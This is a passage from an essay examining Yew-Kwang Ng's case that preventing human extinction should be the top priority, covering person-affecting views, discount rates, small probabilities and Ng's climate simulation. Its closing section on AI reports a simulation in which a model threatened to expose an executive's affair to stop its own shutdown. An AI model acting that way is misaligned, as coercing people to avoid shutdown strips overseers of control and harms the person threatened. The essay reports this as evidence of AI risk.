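The third outcome is better than the second, since it has a higher total and more equality. If having no child were better than the third outcome, it would also be better than the second, which neutrality rules out. So having no child is not better than the third outcome, even though Pia is worse off in the third outcome and the child's existence was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it swallows the harm to Pia. If we apply it to extinction, we might be unable to say that killing everyone alive would be worse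 than survival.

Roberts agrees that Broome's argument defeats unrestricted neutrality. The restricted kind survives, because creating a child with 5 units is not neutral when the same child could have had 8. But Roberts's view has trouble with a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which we could settle a distant planet where most people would be happy and a much smaller number miserable. If only the misery counts, settling the planet seems wrong, and by the same reasoning so does keeping humanity going. Roberts answers that settlement is permissible because each possible person has a very good chance of a good life. Yet Roberts ranks the settled planet below the empty one. By that ranking, almost any realistic human future is worse than extinction, even if it is permissible to bring about. Thomas's approach avoids this because good lives can justify creating a mixed population but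 never require it.

Thornley raises a newer objection based on fission, in which one person splits into several successors who each have an equal claim to continue the original life. Suppose an existing person could split into a huge number of successors whose lives are barely worth living. If their welfare counts fully, a person-affecting view can require great sacrifices to produce them, much as the total view does with ordinary births. If it doesn't, the view leaves out benefits that seem to go to someone who already exists. Thornley concludes that person-affecting views either have the same problems as their rivals or aren't really person-affecting. This removes much of the reason to prefer them, but it depends on trusting our judgement about cases very unlike anything that happens.

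### What extinction would still cost

A sudden extinction would kill about eight billion people, depriving them of the rest of their lives, and many would suffer as they died. Person-affecting views therefore give us a very strong reason to prevent it, even if future people's happiness counts for nothing. But on these views extinction isn't much worse than a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Parfit's comparison between a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most of the harm to the present generation is already done at 99 per cent. Parfit thought that if all generations count equally, the loss of the last 1 per cent makes the greater difference, because it prevents everything that would have followed.

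The views also differ over how much the living should give up. Thornley imagines that we could make our own lives barely worth living to raise the chance of a long and wonderful future. The total view can require this even if the chance of success is less than one in a million. "Hard" person-affecting views forbid it even if success is certain, because it harms existing people for the sake of extra ones, and "soft" views at most permit it.

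Humanity could go extinct without anyone dying early. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years at the cost of being unable to have children, so history ends when they die. Two accounts that do not rest on total welfare have different implications for such cases.

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017) applies contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. People who never exist can't reject anything, so neither their absence nor the loss of civilisation in itself makes extinction wrong. Extinction can be wrong because of the pain, early death and psychological harm it brings to people who do exist. On this view, a last generation that freely chose to have no children, and did not suffer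 for it, would have wronged nobody.

In *On the Survival of Humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) argues that humanity has value in its own right, and that the fitting response is to sustain it. Something of value would therefore be lost in Parfit's case even if everyone had agreed to it. This gives us a reason to keep humanity going, but not to create as many happy people as possible. A small population that lasted would be enough. Frick's account therefore supports Ng's concern about extinction, but not the enormous total of future welfare that Ng uses to rank it above every other problem.

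### How much existing people may refuse

Ng does not expect anyone to follow the total view fully. In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, he writes a person's motivation as *w* + *av*, where *w* is that person's own welfare, *v* is everyone else's, and *a* is the weight the person gives to others' welfare. Ideal morality requires *a* to be 1, and pure self-interest makes it 0. Ng doubts that anyone, even a saint, averages 1 over a long period, and thinks a person can consistently believe in utilitarianism while living with an *a* close to 0. He applies the same reasoning to existing people as a group. Total welfare is the right standard, but we may choose to favour ourselves where meeting it would require large sacrifices from us for people who may never be born.

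How much this weakens the case for preventing extinction depends on what sort of partiality Ng has in mind. If we give potential people less weight, the case changes little. Suppose the happiness of all future people would be a million times that of everyone alive. Someone who gave it a thousandth of the normal weight would still count it as a thousand times as important as the happiness of the living. But in *Happiness*, Ng says that we may be unwilling to sacrifice our own welfare "significantly", even for a much larger gain to potential people. This sounds more like a limit on how much we will sacrifice. If people will give up at most 1 per cent of their welfare, a larger future will not make them give up more than that.

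Ng also moves between describing what people are willing to do and saying what they may do. Our unwillingness to make a sacrifice does not show that we are entitled to refuse it. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen discusses an argument by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that such entitlements tend to shrink as the stakes rise. If that is right, partiality is hardest to defend when extinction is at stake. But a weaker entitlement would also affect ordinary life. McMahan, whom Roberts quotes, sees a dilemma. If we have only a weak reason to create happy people, then we have less reason to prevent extinction than many believe, and if we have a strong one, we have a duty to have children far more often than most people would accept. Ng can say that ideal morality favours more children but that parents may decline. He then has to explain why the living may not refuse, on the same grounds,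 the sacrifices needed to prevent extinction.

The concession does not affect measures that require little sacrifice from the living, or that protect the living enough to make up for the sacrifice. It also does not apply to choices that affect only people in the far future. Ng sees no reason for partiality in those choices and would maximise total welfare.

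## From total welfare to the priority of avoiding extinction

If the happiness of later generations counts in full, the loss from extinction depends on how long humanity would otherwise last and how good life would be. But economists normally give costs and benefits less weight the further in the future they fall, and at the usual discount rates hardly anything more than two centuries away matters. Ng accepts these rates for money but rejects them for welfare.

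### Two discount rates

A dollar invested at 5 per cent becomes $1.05 in a year, so a dollar that arrives next year is worth about 95 cents today. Economists often explain the rate with an equation that Frank Ramsey introduced in 1928:

*r* = δ + η*g*

The economic discount rate, *r*, applies to future consumption, while δ applies to future welfare. Consumption per person grows at rate *g*, and η is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1 per cent. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and η is 2, an extra dollar adds about 4 per cent less welfare each year, because the people who receive it are richer.

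In *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, Ng (2010) applied the equation to the dispute over Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and *g* at 2 per cent, which makes *r* 2.1 per cent and favours strong action now. William Nordhaus preferred a δ of 1.5 per cent and an η of 2, which makes *r* 5.5 per cent and favours waiting. Ng also thinks *r* should be about 5 or 6 per cent, since happiness research suggests that extra consumption quickly loses its value. But he thinks both men set δ too high. In his view, impartiality means not giving people's happiness less weight because they live later, so the only reason to discount it is that it may never come about. δ is then the yearly chance of extinction, which Ng puts below 0.01 per cent.

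The choice of discount rate matters greatly over long periods. In the 2018 lecture, Ng calculates that $10,000 a year for ever, starting in year 201, is worth $11.56 today at 5 per cent. At 0.01 per cent, a constant yearly flow of welfare starting in year 201 is worth about 98 per cent as much as one starting next year.

Ng also works out what each value of δ implies about our survival.

| Chance of surviving | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% | δ = 0.01% |
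|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 years | 0.004% | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 years | almost 0 | 0.005% | 36.8% |

Ng finds even Stern's rate far too pessimistic. By his estimate, our species has lasted about half a million years, and the average vertebrate species lasts two to four million. But nearly all of that record predates nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers. The record also reflects a selection effect, since only a surviving species can look back on its history. Ng accepts that this weakens the evidence but still gives it some weight.

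Some people infer a much higher δ from the absence of alien visitors, which might mean that civilisations rarely last long beyond our stage. Ng replies that the galaxy is 100,000 light years across, so most visitors would need tens of thousands or even millions of years to reach us. This is only a partial answer, because older civilisations could have set out long before our species existed.

### Risks that we can and cannot change

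If our actions cannot change δ, a higher δ gives us less reason to invest in the future. Ng objects that environmental protection may lower δ, and that most economists ignore this. He compares this to owning a house in bushfire country, where a greater danger of fire makes it less sensible to redecorate but more sensible to clear the bush around the house.

If yearly welfare stays constant and the yearly extinction risk is δ, the future has an expected value of about 1/δ years of present welfare. The table uses invented figures to show the gain from permanently removing a man-made risk.

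| Natural risk per year | Man-made risk per year | Future with both risks | Future with natural risk only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 5,000 years | 10,000 years | 5,000 years |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 2,500 years | 10,000 years | 7,500 years |
| 0.03% | 0.01% | 2,500 years | 3,333 years | 833 years |

Removing the man-made risk is more valuable when that risk is larger and when the natural risk is smaller. In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), Ng adds that a rise in the extinction risk can make us less willing to reduce it. If the man-made risk is 0.03 per cent, as in the second row, but we can remove only a third of it, the total risk falls from 0.04 to 0.03 per cent. We gain only 833 years, because the remaining risk still threatens whatever we save.

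In *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, Méjean and colleagues reach a result similar to Ng's. Their model of the climate and the economy includes a risk of extinction, and they find that this risk affects the preferred policy more than ordinary climate damage does.

### What a small reduction is worth

Suppose that yearly welfare stays at its present level and δ is 0.01 per cent, so the expected future is worth about 10,000 years of present welfare. Suppose also that one further danger has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, and that a programme would lower this chance to 0.9 per cent. The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.001 × 10,000, or about 10 years of the world's present welfare.

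If the programme took 1 per cent of everyone's consumption for a century and welfare fell in proportion, the loss would be one year of present welfare, a tenth of the benefit. Ng expects the loss to be much smaller, at least in comfortable societies. People get used to having more, and part of what they enjoy about a high income is that others have less. If losing 1 per cent of consumption lowers welfare by only 0.1 per cent, the benefit is 100 times the loss.

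Ng would combine three methods to compare the value of survival with that of consumption. One is to observe what people pay for safety, but natural selection has probably given us an excessive fear of death, so these payments may overstate how much welfare people expect from the rest of their lives. Ng also relies on happiness surveys, in which people in most countries, including many poor ones, rate their happiness at 7 or more out of 10.

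In the 2018 lecture, Ng describes the 2016 paper's result as a benefit "many thousand times the costs" under very wide ranges of parameters. The illustration above gives a ratio of that size if the same cut in risk takes one year of sacrifice instead of a hundred. The benefit is then 10 years of present welfare and the cost is a thousandth of a year, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. So the ratio depends heavily on how much risk a given sacrifice removes, and we know much less about that than about the discount rate.

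### Ng's simulation

Ng's 2010 paper compares business as usual with two other policies, one that cuts emissions without affecting the risk of extinction and one that cuts them further and lowers that risk.

| | Business as usual | Emission cuts, same risk | Stronger cuts, lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption growth, years 0–100 | 2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Consumption growth, years 100–200 | 1% | 1.52% | 1.6% |
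| Yearly extinction risk, years 100–200 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Yearly extinction risk after year 200 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Expected welfare, years 0–100 | 107.88 | 92.50 | 88.80 |
| Expected welfare, years 100–200 | 94.77 | 91.80 | 91.43 |
| Expected welfare after year 200 | 3,208.87 | 3,211.33 | 4,834.04 |
| Total | 3,411.52 | 3,395.63 | 5,014.27 |

In all three cases η is 2, the extinction risk in the first century is 0.01 per cent a year, and consumption grows by 0.01 per cent a year after year 200. Technology and population growth also raise welfare by 1 per cent a year in the first century, 0.1 per cent in the second and 0.01 per cent after that.

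Emission cuts slightly lower total welfare if they only move consumption from one century to another, but raise it by 47 per cent if they also reduce the risk of extinction. Compared with business as usual, the stronger cuts lower welfare by about 22 units in the first two centuries and raise it by about 1,625 afterwards, more than 70 times the initial loss.

Ng's welfare formula sets the welfare of people today at zero, although he thinks most people are fairly happy. This understates the case for strong cuts, because a higher starting level would make survival more valuable without changing what people lose through slower growth.

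A more serious problem is that Ng assumes the stronger cuts lower the yearly risk permanently. If they lowered it only in the second century, they would raise the chance of surviving that century by about 1 per cent, which is worth about 32 of the 3,209 units that follow. That gain is still larger than the loss of 22, but not by much. Most of the benefit in Ng's simulation therefore comes from assuming that what we do in the next century will still protect people many thousands of years later.

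Ng intended the simulation only as an illustration. In the 2018 lecture he uses a simpler comparison. If income per person grows by 1.5 per cent a year, our descendants in 300 years will be 87 times as rich as we are. If protecting the environment slows growth to 1.4 per cent, they will be about 65 times as rich. Ng thinks they would gladly give up the difference for a better chance of being born.

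### Why expected welfare must be finite

Multiplying risks by very large values may lead to the conclusion that we should give up everything we have. The economist Weitzman reached a similar conclusion in 2009, which he called the "dismal theorem". We do not know how likely the worst climate outcomes are, and their probability may fall only slowly as they get worse. As consumption falls towards zero, the value of an extra unit rises without limit. Taken literally, the theorem implies that we should be willing to give up all our present consumption to avoid such a future.

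Ng had discussed a related problem in 1991, in *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*. If expected future welfare is infinite, any fraction of it is also infinite, so we should refuse to do anything that might lower our chance of survival. The sum can become infinite if larger populations or happier lives increase welfare at least as fast as the risk of extinction reduces its expected value. In Ng's simulation the sum stays finite because welfare eventually grows by only 0.01 per cent a year, less than the yearly risk of extinction.

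Ng argues that the real total must also be finite, because the part of the universe we can reach is finite and so is anyone's capacity for pleasure or pain. If total welfare is finite, an extra unit of consumption cannot have infinite value. Ng adds that we must consume enough to stay alive, or there will be no future generations to benefit.

This removes the infinite value, but a future of finite value can still justify extreme sacrifices. If the future is worth a billion years of present welfare, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 1,000 years of it. To avoid demanding too much of living people, Ng has to rely on his separate concession that they may refuse large sacrifices.

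### How long the risk must stay low

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think humanity is in great danger should put less value on reducing the danger. Suppose that every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20 per cent, the expected future is worth only four centuries like this one. At Ng's rate of about 1 per cent a century, it is worth 99. The cut of 1 in 1,000 that was worth 10 years at Ng's rate is worth only half a year at 20 per cent. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth no more than one extra century, because the next century would carry the same risk.

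We can combine a high risk now with a very valuable future only if we assume that the danger will soon pass. Thorstad calculates the value of a policy that cuts this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent. If the risk falls to 1 per cent per century after two dangerous centuries, the policy is worth about 160 years of present welfare. It is worth about 40 years if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and about 10 if it lasts fifty.

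Ng makes the same assumption when he writes that δ can stay small if we act responsibly in the next century or two, especially once people have settled in space. Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly, because new technology created most of it and later technology will be more powerful. Even safety measures can be dangerous, since a device that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it.

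*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that some dangers come only once. If superintelligent AI is possible and we survive its arrival, we may not face that risk again. The post also argues that uncertainty about δ favours Ng. The future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare at Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent and 10,000 years at Ng's 0.01 per cent. If we think the two rates are equally likely to be right, the future's expected value is 5,500 years, the same as with a constant δ of about 0.018 per cent.

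This reply seems right to me as a defence of Ng's conclusion, which requires only a reasonable chance that the risk will stay low. But we still need grounds for believing in that chance, and the post's figure, a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure our long-term survival, is a subjective guess.

### Very small probabilities

Ng's fifth premise, that we should maximise expected welfare, is most controversial when the probabilities are tiny. Ng cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10,000 trillion people may live in the future. If that is right, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives in expectation. Critics call it fanatical to let such small chances of enormous gains outweigh benefits we can be sure of. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so a project's apparent value may come entirely from a guess.

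Ng compares the risk of extinction to a 1 per cent chance that there is a bomb on your plane, which would be enough to make you change flights. But climate policy costs much more than changing flights, and it removes only part of the risk rather than all of it. Ng also says that even a 0.005 per cent probability of extinction is unacceptable, but whether we should accept a risk depends on what it costs to reduce it.

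Ng can avoid the charge of fanaticism if ordinary policies reduce the risk by about 1 in 1,000. It is doubtful that climate policy can reduce it that much. Ng points out that warming could speed up, for example if methane escapes from under the ocean floor, and that heat could make large areas uninhabitable. But according to *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe from climate change is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. If the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare, removing a risk of 1 in 100,000 is worth about five weeks of it. That is still a lot for the whole world, but far less than the 10 years that a reduction of 1 in 1,000 would be worth. There are also many other reasons to limit climate change.

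### Whether the future will be happy

All these calculations assume that future welfare is positive. Ng expects it to be far higher than today's, mainly because of two technologies. One is electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner observed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received such stimulation. Ordinary pleasures fade as we get more of them, which stops us from overeating, for example. Ng argues that a similar limit would not have evolved for direct stimulation of the pleasure centres, because our ancestors never experienced it. The other technology is genetic engineering, which could raise the level of happiness to which people tend to return after good or bad events.

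Ng admits that powerful technologies may also increase the risk of extinction, making both very good and very short futures more likely. He mentions the possibility of permanent mass suffering, but thinks it is less likely than extinction.

Including animals makes it less certain whether total welfare is positive or negative. In a 1995 paper that proposed a science of animal welfare, Ng used an evolutionary model to argue that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng found an error in the model. The corrected model does not show whether suffering or enjoyment is greater.

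If wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, the effect on Ng's argument depends on what dies out. An event that killed all life would end their suffering, which would count in its favour. If only humans died out, the suffering would continue with nobody left to relieve it. Ng thinks that rescuing animals will take great advances in science, wealth and morality, which gives him a further reason to want humanity to survive. But this reason depends on our descendants choosing to help animals. If they spread animal suffering instead, humanity's survival could reduce total welfare.

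### Counting only people alive now

*The economics of human extinction* (2026), published by the Australian Treasury, is a lecture that the economist and politician Andrew Leigh gave at the University of Tasmania in May 2026. Like Ng, Leigh separates consumption from survival. His formula for social welfare includes a term that equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 forever after extinction. He also rejects ordinary discount rates for lives, because a rate of 5 per cent a year would make Christopher Columbus count for more than all eight billion people alive today.

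Leigh gives more attention than Ng to why governments spend so little on prevention. When one country lowers the risk, every country benefits, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Future people have the most to lose, but they can't vote in today's elections or help pay for prevention.

Leigh also describes a calculation by the economist Charles Jones that gives no weight to future generations. Jones uses what people pay to avoid small risks of death to estimate how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk from AI. His estimate is at least 1 per cent of national income a year in some versions of his model, and more than 8 per cent in the main version.

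If people alive today have 40 years left on average, cutting extinction risk by 1 in 1,000 is worth about two weeks of the world's present welfare to them, compared with 10 years in the earlier illustration, which counts future people as well. Two weeks is enough to justify substantial spending without any of Ng's claims about unborn people, but not to put extinction above every other problem, because many other policies also save lives or relieve suffering now.

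### Artificial intelligence

In 2018 Ng ranked climate change above AI as a threat. He thought AI was far from being able to improve itself, and that machines would need at least many centuries to develop feelings, if they ever did. He doubted that machines without feelings could really want anything, though he accepted that a badly programmed one might do harm in the way a guided missile does. He feared that early regulation would hold back a useful technology. He also thought that replacement by AI might be an advance, as the evolution of humans from apes was, if AIs could feel and were capable of much greater welfare than we are. Under Ng's theory, welfare matters whoever has it, and humanity has no special claim to survive. If the AIs felt nothing, replacement would be as great a loss as any other extinction.

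Since then, AI models have begun to work as agents that use tools and help with AI research. Leigh describes a simulation by the AI company Anthropic in which a model threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Such harmful behaviour does not depend on whether the model feels anything. Leigh calls advanced AI probably the most dangerous technology humans have created. He cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control, was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. If the real risk of extinction is even a tenth of the lower figure, the expected loss from AI in the illustration above is 50 years of present welfare, compared with five weeks for climate change on Halstead's best guess. On those estimates, Ng's own method would put AI first, provided that we can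 reduce the risk.
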